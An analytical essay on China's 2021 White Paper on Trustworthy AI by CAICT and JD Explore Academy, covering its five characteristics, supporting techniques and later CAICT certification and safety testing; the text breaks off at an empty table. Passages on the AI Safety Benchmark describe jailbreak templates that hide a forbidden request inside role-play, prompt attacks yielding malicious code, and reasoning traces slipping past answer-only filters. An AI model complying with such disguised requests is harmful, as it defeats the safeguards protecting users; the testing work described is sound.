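# The 2021 Chinese White Paper on Trustworthy AI by CAICT and JD Explore Academy

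## Who wrote the white paper and what it argues

The *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (可信人工智能白皮书, 2021) is a Chinese report on how to build artificial intelligence that people have good reason to rely on. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, wrote it with JD Explore Academy, a research unit of the e-commerce company JD.com. They name five characteristics that an AI system should have: it should be reliable and controllable, transparent and explainable, protective of data, clear about who is responsible, and diverse and inclusive. Similar lists were common by 2021, and CAICT and JD devote much of the paper to how a company could meet these requirements and how an outsider could check.

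The OECD's catalogue of AI policies, in its entry *White Paper on Trustworthy AI*, lists the document as non-binding and names China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) as the responsible organisation.

### The authors and the release

CAICT belongs to MIIT, which is the main reason to read the white paper as more than the opinion of some researchers. Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, wrote in MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021) that CAICT often represents the ministry's position. This white paper may not, but a Chinese AI company would still have had good reason to pay attention to it.

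JD Explore Academy was only months old at the time. JD's announcement *Top AI Scholar Heads JD Explore Academy* lists six fields of work for it, from quantum computing to "ethics and science". Its first director was Tao Dacheng, a specialist in machine learning and computer vision with more than 500 papers and several Australian honours. Tao was also a vice president of JD.com, according to Tsinghua University's staff profile *Dacheng Tao*. The white paper was therefore a joint work by CAICT, which answered to the ministry that oversees the industry, and an academy that answered to a company in that industry.

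CAICT published the paper on 9 July 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* and CSET (2023). CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, published a full English translation on 25 August. The paper came out during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, which ran in Shanghai from 8 to 10 July, and He Wei (2021) reported the release from there for China Daily in *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for*. Tao also spoke at the conference's "Trusted AI Forum", according to *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*, a set of slides by CAICT's Wang Yuntao (Wang, 2023). The slides give no year for the talk, but its content matches what Tao told China Daily that week, so this was probably the launch event. The organisers' closing report, 世界人工智能大会 (2021), lists the paper among the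 conference's results and describes it as the first of its kind in the country. Sheehan more carefully calls it China's first *high-profile* white paper on the subject.

### Where the authors trace the idea

CAICT and JD credit the computer scientist He Jifeng with introducing the term "trustworthy AI" in China in November 2017, at one of the Xiangshan Science Conferences, a series of small scientific meetings. *可信能力将成为AI下一个“决胜点”*, an article by Wang Chun (王春, 2026) for Science and Technology Daily, also dates He Jifeng's proposal to 2017. He Jifeng's current view, as Wang Chun reports it, is close to the white paper's thesis. He Jifeng holds that declaring principles is not enough and that trustworthiness has to be built into the whole development process, partly through formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software behaves as specified.

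The white paper also draws on a speech by Xi Jinping. At a Politburo study session in October 2018, Xi asked officials to ensure "the security, reliability, and controllability of artificial intelligence", and the authors quote him in the first paragraph of their preface. The quoted passage does not contain the word "trustworthy", but it supplied the wording for one of the five characteristics, "reliable and controllable". It also gave political cover to a subject that could otherwise look like a foreign import.

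The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a government-sponsored industry body that works closely with CAICT, followed with a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and guidelines on trustworthy AI in 2020. This sequence fits a general observation by Charlotte Stix, an AI governance researcher, that governments do not necessarily originate such terms and often pick them up from other groups (Stix 2022).

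According to the white paper, JD's own claim goes back to October 2019. Bowen Zhou, the company's technology chief at the time, set out the idea in *Trustworthy AI* (Zhou, 2020), a January 2020 post with six dimensions: fairness, accountability, value alignment, robustness, reproducibility and explainability. Zhou repeated them at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that November, according to Sina Technology's *京东周伯文谈AI挑战* (2020). The white paper added data protection to the list and dropped value alignment, the demand that a system's aims fit human values, as a heading.

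Zhou's post also suggests why a company would want a document like this. Zhou wrote that Ford built the Model T in 1908 and American seat belt rules came about sixty years later, but people benefited from cars in the meantime. A method that companies can apply themselves is useful to those that expect to build AI before the laws are ready.

### The argument for a method

The authors argue that AI has caused a crisis of trust, with five kinds of causes listed in He Wei's report: insecure algorithms, opaque models, biased decisions learned from data, uncertainty over who is liable, and leaks of private information. Each corresponds to one of the five characteristics meant to address it. Most of the evidence comes from well-known cases, three of which need correction or more detail.

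As an example of insecure algorithms, the white paper cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. It says the car failed to recognise a person in time. The US National Transportation Safety Board found, however, that the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then kept reclassifying her (as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else) and discarded the record of her movement with every change, so it never determined where she was going. Uber's engineers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver, who was supposed to step in, was looking at a phone.

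As an example of opacity, the white paper describes a Texas school that withdrew an AI system for rating teachers after it could not justify disputed ratings and the teachers protested. This is almost certainly the Houston case, which the paper describes inaccurately. Houston's whole school district used the ratings, and they came from a statistical model that estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test scores, not from deep learning. Teachers could not check their scores because the vendor, SAS, treated the formula as a trade secret. They sued, and the district settled after a federal judge let their due-process claim go forward in 2017. Disclosing the formula would have helped the teachers, but a technique for explaining neural networks would not have.

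The example of the privacy problem is ZAO, a Chinese face-swapping app. It went viral at the end of August 2019, and users soon noticed terms that gave the company free, permanent and transferable rights over their images. MIIT called in the operators within days, and the company rewrote the terms. The scandal was about what the terms allowed rather than escaped data, so "leak" is the wrong word for it.

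These cases show failures by AI systems or the companies behind them. A "crisis of trust" would have to be a change in what the public believes, which the cases do not measure. Li, Qi and colleagues (2021), who were JD-linked researchers, made the same inference in a survey a few months later, writing that flaws in AI systems erode people's trust in AI. The claim is plausible, but any crisis of trust did not stop the Chinese AI industry from growing 15 percent in 2020, to 303.1 billion yuan, according to CAICT figures cited in He Wei's article.

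The white paper then turns to the principles meant to prevent these failures, and argues that governments, standards bodies and companies already agree on what good AI looks like. Sheehan compares this part of the paper to a literature review, running from the G20's AI principles to projects at IBM and the Linux Foundation. Wang's slides cite a compendium of 84 ethics documents and list their common elements as transparency, security, fairness, accountability and privacy. The compendium is a 2019 study by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, who found that the documents converged on a handful of principles but differed substantially over what the principles meant and how to carry them out. CSET's *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* describes a related gap, between policymakers and engineers who use the same terms in different senses.

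If everyone agrees on ethical principles and AI systems still fail, then something is missing between the principles and the products. One problem is ethics washing, which means publishing ethical commitments as a substitute for changing anything. Wang calls this "moral whitewashing" in slides that also criticize companies for shelving their principles. In the same slides, Wang writes, "It's hard to get programmers to solve ethical problems!" Programmers need specific instructions, such as comparing error rates across groups before release, because being told to be fair doesn't tell them what to do.

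The white paper concludes that AI needs a systematic engineering method that turns each principle into requirements, techniques and tests. An earlier Chinese survey, *中国人工智能的伦理原则及其治理技术发展*, had similarly argued that principles would need "governance technology" to take effect, such as explainable AI and rigorous safety testing. But it also warned that these techniques were still too immature for wide commercial use. A method built on immature tools can become a more expensive form of ethics washing, with test reports replacing mission statements.

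Another weakness of the argument is that it shows principles alone are not enough but does not show that engineering is what's needed. A lawsuit ended the Houston ratings, and public anger and a ministry's intervention changed ZAO's terms. The white paper does recommend measures beyond engineering, including more legislation on trustworthy AI, commercial insurance for AI risks, and caution in research on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-like abilities.

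### The definition and the layers

The white paper defines trustworthiness as the degree to which one can rely on certain inherent properties of an AI system, product or service, such as its security, reliability, explainability and accountability. It defines trustworthy AI as the effort to meet ethical requirements through technology and engineering practice while balancing innovation against risk. The term therefore covers both a quality of the finished product and a way of working. Wang's slides use the second meaning, describing trustworthy AI as "A Systematic Methodology for Implementing Governance Principles". The two meanings are not equivalent, since a firm may follow every step of a method and still ship a system that fails.

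The white paper arranges its method in layers, from the general to the practical. Ethics and law, at the top, set the aims. The five characteristics, in the layer below, restate those aims as requirements for a system.

The next layer down, supporting technology, consists of research techniques for making systems stable under attack, explaining their outputs, protecting private data and reducing unfairness. Tao called these four qualities the "rulers" for judging trustworthiness. The fifth characteristic, clear responsibility, has no ruler. Algorithms can't settle who must pay when a car hits someone, so that column in Wang's version of the diagram appropriately lists mostly administrative measures: system logs, user rights and obligations, and a compensation mechanism.

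Company practice comes below the technology. It covers a firm's culture and management, and the three stages of a product's life: planning and design, development and testing, and operation. Each characteristic creates tasks during these stages. Under "reliable and controllable", for instance, designers should ensure that a human can take over, and operators should monitor the running system.

The bottom layer, industry practice, consists of shared standards and of assessments that check for robustness, reproducibility, traceability and fairness. CAICT had a direct interest in this layer because it had opened a "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" programme in April 2021, three months before the paper came out.

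The layers depend on measurement because a "degree" of reliance needs a scale. At the launch, Tao told China Daily that the "first and foremost task" was to find ways to quantify algorithms, models and systems on the four qualities. No agreed scale existed. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), a technical report from the international standards bodies, expressly excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope. The columns of the diagram are also less independent than they look. Li and colleagues point out that the need for privacy can limit how fully an output is explained, so improving one quality may weaken another.

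### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to depend on a system. Trustworthiness is the property of the system that would make this attitude sensible. People can trust or distrust a system whether or not it is trustworthy.

The white paper does not clearly separate trust, which is a fact about people, from trustworthiness, which is a fact about machines. It starts from a crisis of trust, prescribes trustworthiness, and promises that concrete requirements inside companies will raise society's trust in AI. The preface combines the two in a single sentence, which credits the EU and the United States with making both "the enhancement of user trust and the development of trustworthy AI" central to their governance. The two are easy to confuse in Chinese because 可信 means roughly "fit to be believed", and Wang's English slides translate it interchangeably as "trustworthy"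 and "trusted".

The white paper implicitly assumes that people will trust AI if it deserves trust. Its own cases are evidence against this. Large numbers of people uploaded photos of their faces to ZAO before anyone had read the terms. The safety driver in Tempe trusted the car far too much, and less trust might have saved a life. In Houston, teachers would have had no confidence in even a perfectly accurate score, because they could not verify it.

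In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech staged a fire alarm and had a robot guide people out. All 26 participants followed it, although half had just watched it do badly at a simpler navigation task. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found the opposite error in 2015. People who saw a forecasting algorithm make mistakes tended to stop using it, even when they had also seen it forecast better than a person.

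Some philosophers raise a more basic objection, that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. In *人工智能可以作为置信对象吗*, a defence of the concept of trustworthy AI from Fudan University, He Li (何丽, 2023) traces the dispute to a model of trust between persons that centres on the one who trusts. He Li proposes looking instead at the features that make AI worthy of trust. This approach justifies the term and fits the white paper's list of characteristics well, but it does not support the promise of greater public trust, which depends on whether people can tell a system that has these features from one that lacks them. Most users have only someone else's assurance, such as a certificate from a testing body, and that assurance is only as reliable as the test behind it.

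## The five characteristics and what each requires

CAICT and JD give testing bodies five characteristics to test for, and support the list with a survey of 84 ethics documents that Wang's slides also cite. For the survey, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) coded the documents by hand and counted how many raised each of eleven principles.

| Principle in the survey | Documents (of 84) | Counterpart in the white paper |
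|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Transparent and explainable |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Diversity and inclusiveness |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | The "reliable" in "reliable and controllable" |
| Responsibility | 60 | Clear responsibility |
| Privacy | 47 | Data protection |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | None |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | None |
| Trust | 28 | The aim of the whole framework |
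| Sustainability | 14 | None |
| Dignity | 13 | None |
| Solidarity | 6 | None |

Only the five principles with a direct counterpart appear in more than half of the 84 documents. Beneficence fell two documents short. This count shows what organisations like to publish, which is weak evidence about what matters most. It also leaves out much of the world, because Jobin and colleagues included only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. None came from China.

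A closer precedent for the list is the self-discipline pledge that AIIA drafted in 2019. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), Articles 5 to 9 of the pledge cover the same five characteristics in the same order. AIIA released the draft on 31 May, according to New America's *Translation* (2019), before the survey came out in June. CAICT and JD therefore probably used the survey to support a list that Chinese industry already had.

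The pledge also opens with articles on human freedom, dignity and well-being, which have no counterpart among the five characteristics. The five describe how a system works and hardly cover its purpose. A gambling app could ruin its users even if it ran reliably, explained its recommendations, protected their data, kept good logs and treated every group alike.

"Controllable" is not among the survey's eleven principles, but it appears regularly in Chinese policy. Xi used the word in 2018, and the national AI governance principles of 2019 included "security and controllability", as He Wei reported. CAICT (2024), in *人工智能风险治理报告*, quotes a 2023 initiative in which Xi again asked for controllability, along with safety, reliability and fairness. The word does not specify who should be in control. In 2014 China's banking regulator told banks to adopt "secure and controllable" technology, partly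 to make them less dependent on foreign suppliers. In the white paper, the word mostly means that an operator can step in.

### Reliable and controllable

A reliable and controllable system works safely throughout its life, and people can supervise it and take over quickly. During development, engineers also have to protect it against attacks, mainly through adversarial training.

A neural network learns by calculating which changes to its internal numbers would reduce its errors. An attacker can run a similar calculation to find which small changes to an input would increase the errors. The result may be a photo that looks normal to people but fools the network. The attack also works with physical objects. Wang's slides mention a pair of specially patterned glasses that the Chinese company RealAI reportedly used to unlock 19 phones.

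In adversarial training, developers turn this attack on their own model. They take a training image, find the small change that raises the model's error most, and train the model to give the right answer anyway. They repeat this across the training data. In symbols, they look for the internal numbers $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

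where $x$ is the input, $y$ the right answer, $L$ the error, and $\delta$ a change no larger than $\varepsilon$. The attacker's problem is inside the brackets and the developer's is outside.

This protects a model only against the kinds of change that developers thought to include. The JD researchers' survey of October 2021, *Trustworthy AI: From Principles to Practices*, gives more technical detail than the white paper. Li and colleagues describe an arms race in which new attacks defeated ordinary adversarial training, researchers built a defence against them, and further attacks defeated that defence. Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

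Tao measures this characteristic by stability, which Wang's slides define as the ability to resist malicious attacks. That covers only part of the problem. Nobody attacked the Uber car in Tempe, and a car could score well on stability and still fail to understand a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. Li and colleagues use a wider term, robustness, which includes faulty inputs and situations missing from the training data.

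For control, CAICT and JD suggest a "one-button shutdown". That would suit a video recommendation system, but a car in fast traffic needs a safe way to stop, which engineers call a fail-safe. Li and colleagues describe similar mechanisms for drones that have to land after a failure. A shutdown button also works only if someone notices the problem in time, which the safety driver in Tempe did not.

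### Transparent and explainable

Li and colleagues define transparency as disclosing information about a system's whole life cycle, such as its data sources and intended use, and explainability as understanding how a model reaches a decision. The white paper calls for both. The version of the framework in Wang's slides includes an explanation of the system's intent, a label telling users that it uses AI, and an assessment of how interpretable it is. Tao judges this characteristic by whether humans can understand the system's decisions.

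One technique in the white paper is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which explains one decision at a time. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application. LIME generates many variants of the application, such as one with a slightly higher income or a smaller debt, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the outputs, giving more weight to the variants closest to the real application. The formula might show that the decision depended heavily on the applicant's debts and hardly at all on income.

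This formula only approximates the behaviour of the bank's model near one application, and the model doesn't use it. Li and colleagues warn that tiny changes to the input can change an explanation, and that it is hard to judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model. An applicant could pay off a debt because of an explanation and still be rejected.

CAICT and JD accept that explanation techniques are immature. For now, they propose reproducibility as a substitute, which means keeping records that let someone else repeat a result. According to Li and colleagues, these records should cover code, data, documentation, software, hardware and configuration. Repeating a result doesn't explain it or show that it is unbiased, but it helps when people mainly need to check the result, as the Houston teachers did.

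### Data protection

Under the pledge, companies should collect personal information only where this is lawful, legitimate and necessary, and should take special care with minors. The white paper applies this by having designers assess the risks of the data, developers govern it and apply privacy techniques, and operators monitor its security. Deleting people's names is not enough to protect their privacy. Li and colleagues cite research in which 15 demographic attributes made 99 percent of the participants unique.

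Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a published result. Suppose a hospital publishes its number of HIV patients every day. If the number rises by one on the day your neighbour goes in, you may have learned your neighbour's diagnosis. The hospital can prevent this by adding a random number to the count. Formally, a randomised procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and any set of results $S$,

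$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one patient's presence can make any result at most about 10.5 percent likelier. The standard method for counts would change the published number by an average of ten patients. An error that size hardly matters in a national statistic, but it makes the figure for a small ward useless. Each further release weakens the protection. Developers can apply the same idea to training by limiting how much one person's record can change the model and adding noise to each update.

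Federated learning lets several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. With hospitals, it works like this:

1. A central server sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients and sends back only the changes to the model.
3. The server averages the changes, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more patients, and updates the model.
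4. The server sends out the new version, and the process repeats.

The records never leave the hospitals, but CAICT and JD admit that private information can still leak. The changes the hospitals send depend on the records, so someone who sees the changes can sometimes reconstruct part of the data. Hospitals can use differential privacy to add noise to the changes before sending them, though this reduces accuracy.

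Neither technique would have prevented the ZAO scandal, because a company can claim broad rights over data even if it stores that data safely. The requirement to collect only necessary data addresses that problem better than either technique.

### Clear responsibility

Jobin and colleagues found that ethics documents rarely define responsibility and differ on who bears it. Some name developers, while others name designers, institutions or the industry. The pledge is more practical because it calls for companies to set out rights and obligations at each stage, so that people can quickly find the responsible party after harm occurs.

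The main tool for this is the audit, which in the white paper covers data, training and evaluation. An auditor might ask where the data came from, how developers trained the model that caused the harm, and which tests it passed before release. Li and colleagues distinguish internal audits, which protect trade secrets, from external audits, which build more public trust.

Clear responsibility is the only characteristic for which the white paper describes no supporting technology. It could have described some, because software can at least preserve the evidence needed to assign responsibility. Li and colleagues list several suitable techniques, including logs of a system's decisions, records of where data came from and how developers processed it, and blockchains that make those records hard to alter.

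Good evidence does not settle who is to blame. Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash almost step by step, but Arizona prosecutors still had to decide whom to hold responsible for Herzberg's death. They declined to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### Diversity and inclusiveness

This characteristic is broader than fairness. The pledge calls for diverse research staff, comprehensive training data and repeated tests for discrimination by race, gender, nationality, age or religion. Wang's slides add a varied product range and better channels for feedback. Tao, however, measures only fairness, which the slides define circularly as AI treating all users fairly.

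CAICT and JD distinguish individual from group fairness. Individual fairness means that similar people get similar results, so someone must decide which similarities count. Group fairness compares results across groups, and Li and colleagues describe three versions. "Independence" requires equal approval rates. "Separation" requires equal approval rates among equally qualified people. "Sufficiency" requires that applicants who receive the same decision be equally likely to be qualified, whatever their group.

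These criteria can conflict even when a model makes no mistakes. Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from the north of a city and 100 from the south. In the north 60 applicants would repay, and in the south 40 would. A perfect model approves only the applicants who would repay, and all of them. It satisfies separation and sufficiency but not independence, because it approves 60 percent of northern applicants and only 40 percent of southern ones.

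Now suppose the bank must approve 50 applicants from each group. It rejects 10 northerners who would have repaid and accepts 10 southerners who won't. A creditworthy northerner now has an 83 percent chance of a loan, compared with 100 percent for a creditworthy southerner, so separation fails. One in five loans to southerners goes bad and no loans to northerners do, so sufficiency fails too.

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) estimated a trade-off of this kind using records from Broward County, Florida. It simulated a rule under which courts detain equal shares of each racial group, with the total number of detainees fixed. Under this rule, 17 percent of detainees were low-risk defendants, and violent reoffending among released defendants rose by an estimated 9 percent.

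Equal approval rates may still be justified. If southerners repay less often because banks have long charged them higher interest, lending based on a perfect forecast preserves their disadvantage, and a society may decide to accept some bad loans to end it.

The white paper's example of unfairness is COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. CAICT and JD place it in Chicago's courts and treat its discrimination against Black people as proven. But the best-known evidence comes from Broward County, Florida, where ProPublica, an American news organisation, obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people. "Proven" is also too strong, because whether COMPAS discriminates depends on how fairness is measured.

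*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS between ProPublica and Northpointe, the company behind it. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had labelled 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28.0 percent of Black defendants and 47.7 percent of white defendants low-risk. Northpointe replied that similar proportions of Black and white defendants labelled high-risk went on to reoffend. Both were right about the numbers, but ProPublica was using separation and Northpointe was using sufficiency.

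An imperfect tool can't satisfy both when the groups reoffend at different rates, as *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) demonstrates. The reason is a simple identity:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

$p$ is the share of a group that reoffends. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders labeled high-risk, FNR is the share of reoffenders labeled low-risk, and PPV is the share of people labeled high-risk who reoffend. In the Broward data, $p$ was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, according to *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60 percent and an FNR of 35 percent in both groups. The identity then gives an FPR of 45 percent for Black defendants and 28 percent for white defendants, a gap that comes entirely from the difference in $p$.

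*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* offers a partial solution, in which a tool can produce numerical scores that match the real risk in each group and high- and low-risk labels with equal error rates. But the same identity still applies to the labels, so "high-risk" will mean a higher chance of reoffending in one group than in the other.

The value of $p$ may be inaccurate because ProPublica counted new criminal charges rather than new crimes committed. If police charge Black people more readily for the same conduct, the data exaggerate the difference between the groups, which weakens Northpointe's defence.

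CAICT and JD let the choice of fairness measure depend on the application, which is sensible because a missed diagnosis and a wrongful detention are different harms. But this also lets a company run every test and report only the one its product passes. Requiring companies to choose the measure before testing, and to publish their reasons, would have prevented this.

### Conflicts between the requirements

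The white paper acknowledges that its requirements can conflict but does not say how to rank them. Some of these conflicts are hard to avoid. For example, a bank that wants to test its model for ethnic bias needs to know its customers' ethnicity, but data protection gives it a reason not to collect that information. Jobin and colleagues had pointed out this tension between fairness and privacy in the survey that CAICT and JD rely on. Li and colleagues add that detailed disclosure can help hackers, and that robustness and fairness can undermine each other during training.

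A company therefore can't simply improve each characteristic in turn. It also can't add up its scores unless someone has decided how much privacy is worth a given gain in fairness. A single ranking for all AI systems would probably be a mistake, since braking systems and recruitment tools need different priorities. But CAICT and JD could have said who should set the priorities for each system and required a record of the reasons. Without such a rule, the developer sets them, often without telling anyone.

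### Large models and agents

The white paper came out before ChatGPT, and most of its techniques suit models that make one narrow decision at a time. They apply less well to large models, which can write text and perform many different tasks. The concerns still apply, and *大模型可信赖研究报告* (SenseTime and CAICT, 2023) again lists attacks, privacy leaks and bias among the risks.

Adversarial training still helps, but listing the ways someone might phrase a harmful request is much harder than limiting the changes to an image. LIME can show which words influenced a single answer, but it explains little of a long chain of reasoning. Federated learning can't protect personal information that a developer has already collected from the public web. Li and colleagues noted that some large models had reproduced private addresses from their training text, and that outsiders could hardly afford to repeat the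 training. Group fairness is calculated the same way when a large model approves loans, but there is no approval rate to compare when it writes a story.

Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, are harder for people to control. An agent may send messages, change files and make payments faster than a supervisor can follow, and shutting it down won't reverse those actions. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), which builds on the white paper, describes defences for AI as still exploratory and traditional management methods as a poor fit.

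## How the framework was used in Chinese testing and policy

To support companies, CAICT and JD wanted industry bodies to write shared standards, outside assessors to test products against them, insurers to cover losses caused by AI, and the government to legislate faster. They also proposed regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets a company try out a new product on a small scale, under supervision and with some of the usual rules relaxed.

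Most of this depends on third-party assessment. An insurer can't set a premium without some idea of how often a system fails, and a regulator needs evidence before allowing a product to leave the sandbox.

The white paper's most speculative proposal concerns artificial general intelligence. CAICT and JD want researchers to start early on making such systems trustworthy, but they also want research into how to build them. Someone can reasonably support both goals. However, CSET's description of this approach as "cautious" in its summary of the white paper is only half right, because most people would not describe the second goal that way.

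### Certificates and risk grades

Testing began before the white paper came out. In 2020 AIIA published results for 16 AI systems from 11 companies, and CAICT's programme followed in April 2021. *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (Sheehan, 2022) reports that CAICT issued its first batch of trustworthy AI certificates, for face recognition, in November 2021. Face recognition was a sensible place to begin because it does one narrow job and researchers already knew how to attack it.

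Large models needed a different kind of test, so in April 2024 CAICT, working through AIIA, launched the AI Safety Benchmark. According to CAICT's 2024 report, the first version had more than 500,000 test inputs about official red lines, information leaks and social ethics. Testers also had over 80 templates for attacking a model through its prompt. A template might, for example, put a forbidden request inside a role-play to check whether a model that refuses the plain request will comply with the disguised one. By January 2026 the benchmark had more than a million pieces of test data, according to CAICT's 2026 report, and version 2.0 covered five areas: content, protection, applications, scenarios and frontier risks.

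CAICT graded 15 models in July 2025. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, in the newsletter ChinAI, one model posed a "controllable" risk, three a low risk, nine a medium risk and two a high risk. Nine of the models came from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM and two from DeepSeek, so the grades may reflect Alibaba's product line more than Chinese AI in general.

ChinAI treats these as tests of coding models. CAICT built a test set by taking code from real open-source projects, turning it into risky examples and adding prompt attacks to produce malicious instructions. The set has more than 15,000 items and covers nine programming languages, 14 basic functions and 13 methods of attack. The July grades probably came from this set. If so, a good grade means that a model is hard to trick into writing harmful code, but a buyer can't use it to judge whether the model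 treats loan applicants fairly.

Some of CAICT's other findings are unflattering to Chinese developers. Together with Ant Group, CAICT examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 writes out before it answers, and found that 6 percent of it touched on sensitive categories. A filter that checks only the final answer would miss this. Another Chinese reasoning model's harmful output tripled when testers tried to coax it into producing such content. CAICT also found that language models made things up in more than 10 percent of their outputs, and that models that handle images as well as text did so in more than 30 percent.

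In its 2026 report, CAICT called existing methods for identifying and testing AI risks seriously inadequate and admitted that results from different organisations were hard to compare. There was still no agreed scale of the kind Tao had wanted in 2021.

For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, with certificates and published results to follow. ChinAI lists tests of AI smartphones, platforms for developing large models, and how much coding an AI can do by itself.

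### The "Trusted AI" label and rent seeking

CAICT also uses the word "trusted" for tests that have little to do with trust. In 2025 the Chinese AI company SenseTime announced that its SenseNova model had received the top rating, Level 4+, in CAICT's "Trusted AI Multimodal Large Model Evaluation". SenseTime's *A First in China* describes the evaluation's four modules (core capabilities, comprehension, generation and specialised testing), which have more than 30 indicators. The model strengths it lists include combining text with images, working across many industries and being easy to use.

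These are useful qualities in a model, but none of them is among the five characteristics. A company naturally emphasises its product's strengths in an announcement, and the specialised tests may have included some on safety. But a model can understand videos very well without being secure, explainable or accountable, and a customer who saw "Trusted AI" and "Level 4+" could easily mistake a capability rating for a safety rating.

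In 2022, Sheehan suggested that, depending on how rigorous it was, certification could speed up research on explaining algorithms or become bureaucratic rent seeking, in which an agency gains money or influence by issuing certificates that improve nothing.

The best evidence against rent seeking is that CAICT rated 11 of 15 models as medium or high risk in July 2025, which an assessor that only wanted to please its customers would not have done. But CAICT anonymised most of the detailed results, while companies such as SenseTime can advertise their good ones, so the public hears about successes by name and about failures mostly as statistics. CAICT also helps write the standards, runs the tests and issues the certificates, and it relies on the industry to take part. In 2023, it co-wrote a report on trustworthy large models with SenseTime.

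There is little sign of the breakthrough in explaining AI models that Sheehan thought possible. In January 2026 CAICT wrote that AI models were becoming more of a "black box", and that explanation techniques still needed to move from the laboratory into wide use. Certification may not be to blame, since larger models would have made explanation harder anyway. CAICT could test whether certification improves systems by testing successive versions of the same products and publishing the results by name. If failures fell more among certified products than among similar uncertified ones, that would be much better evidence than a growing number of certificates.

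### Rules, tests and ethics committees

Sheehan saw the tests CAICT built as one of three approaches to AI governance in China, each backed by a different part of the bureaucracy. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) wrote binding rules, starting with a draft of thirty rules for recommendation algorithms in August 2021. The Ministry of Science and Technology asked universities, laboratories and companies to set up ethics committees and largely supervise themselves.

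The CAC had the most power and the most mature approach, but Sheehan expected it to need CAICT's help. If a regulator requires companies to explain their algorithms, someone has to decide what counts as an explanation. The CAC's three-year road map for algorithms also mentioned trustworthy algorithms and ethics committees, and Sheehan thought the other two ministries had probably asked for these additions. The additions may be the earliest influence of CAICT's work on CAC policy, but that depends on Sheehan's informed guess about who requested them.

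By March 2023, CAICT was applying its framework to the kinds of algorithm that the CAC regulated. Wang's slides begin with recommendation systems and the problem of the "information cocoon", in which people see more and more of what they already like. An online shop's system narrows millions of items down to thousands, then to hundreds, and ranks what remains. Wang suggests changes at several points in this process:

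- Users get a way to report recommendations they dislike. Few people bother, so the system also learns from items they recently saw and did not click.
- The system looks for people's clicks across different categories and uses them to suggest something less familiar.
- It brings in seasonal goods before holidays or when particular fruit and vegetables come to market.
- The company keeps logs of users' behaviour and of what the system recommended, so that reviewers can check it later.

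Wang credits these ideas to "corporate research", and the shopping example reflects that origin. Offering someone cherries in June may broaden what they buy, but it doesn't help a person who reads only one kind of news. The logs and the complaint channel are closer to the white paper's aims, since they help people find out what happened and object to it.

Wang recommends that deep synthesis (AI-made or AI-altered faces, voices and video) carry a visible label for users and a hidden watermark that lets regulators trace the source. Wang also recommends that developers filter private data, including faces, out of their material before launch and keep monitoring the content afterward. The CAC's deep synthesis rules had taken effect two months earlier and already required labels, so CAICT was doing more to help companies comply with the rules than to shape them.

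This division of labour has lasted. In the 2026 guide *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan describes the CAC as the regulator and MIIT as "tech support", with CAICT among the bodies that do the technical work. But the CAC also set up its own system for registering AI models and testing them before release. Chinese developers must take these tests, while CAICT's assessment is voluntary. For most of the past five years, the CAC concentrated on political content.

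### What CAICT kept

The white paper's clearest influence is on CAICT itself. In its *Artificial Intelligence White Paper* of April 2022, CAICT made trustworthiness and safety one of three dimensions of AI's development, alongside innovation and engineering. In its 2024 report on AI risks, CAICT cited the 2021 paper and adopted all five of its characteristics as guiding principles, with small wording changes ("data protection" became "privacy protection"). But CAICT did not treat the list as fixed. Elsewhere in the same report, it named its core principles as safety, transparency, fairness and accountability.

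CAICT's 2026 report credits the white paper in its foreword but does not repeat the five characteristics. It arranges its advice by who is acting (a model's developer, the organisation that deploys it, or the one that uses it) and divides the work into management and technology. Much of the old content is still there under other headings:

| Characteristic in 2021 | Closest advice or example in 2026 |
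|---|---|
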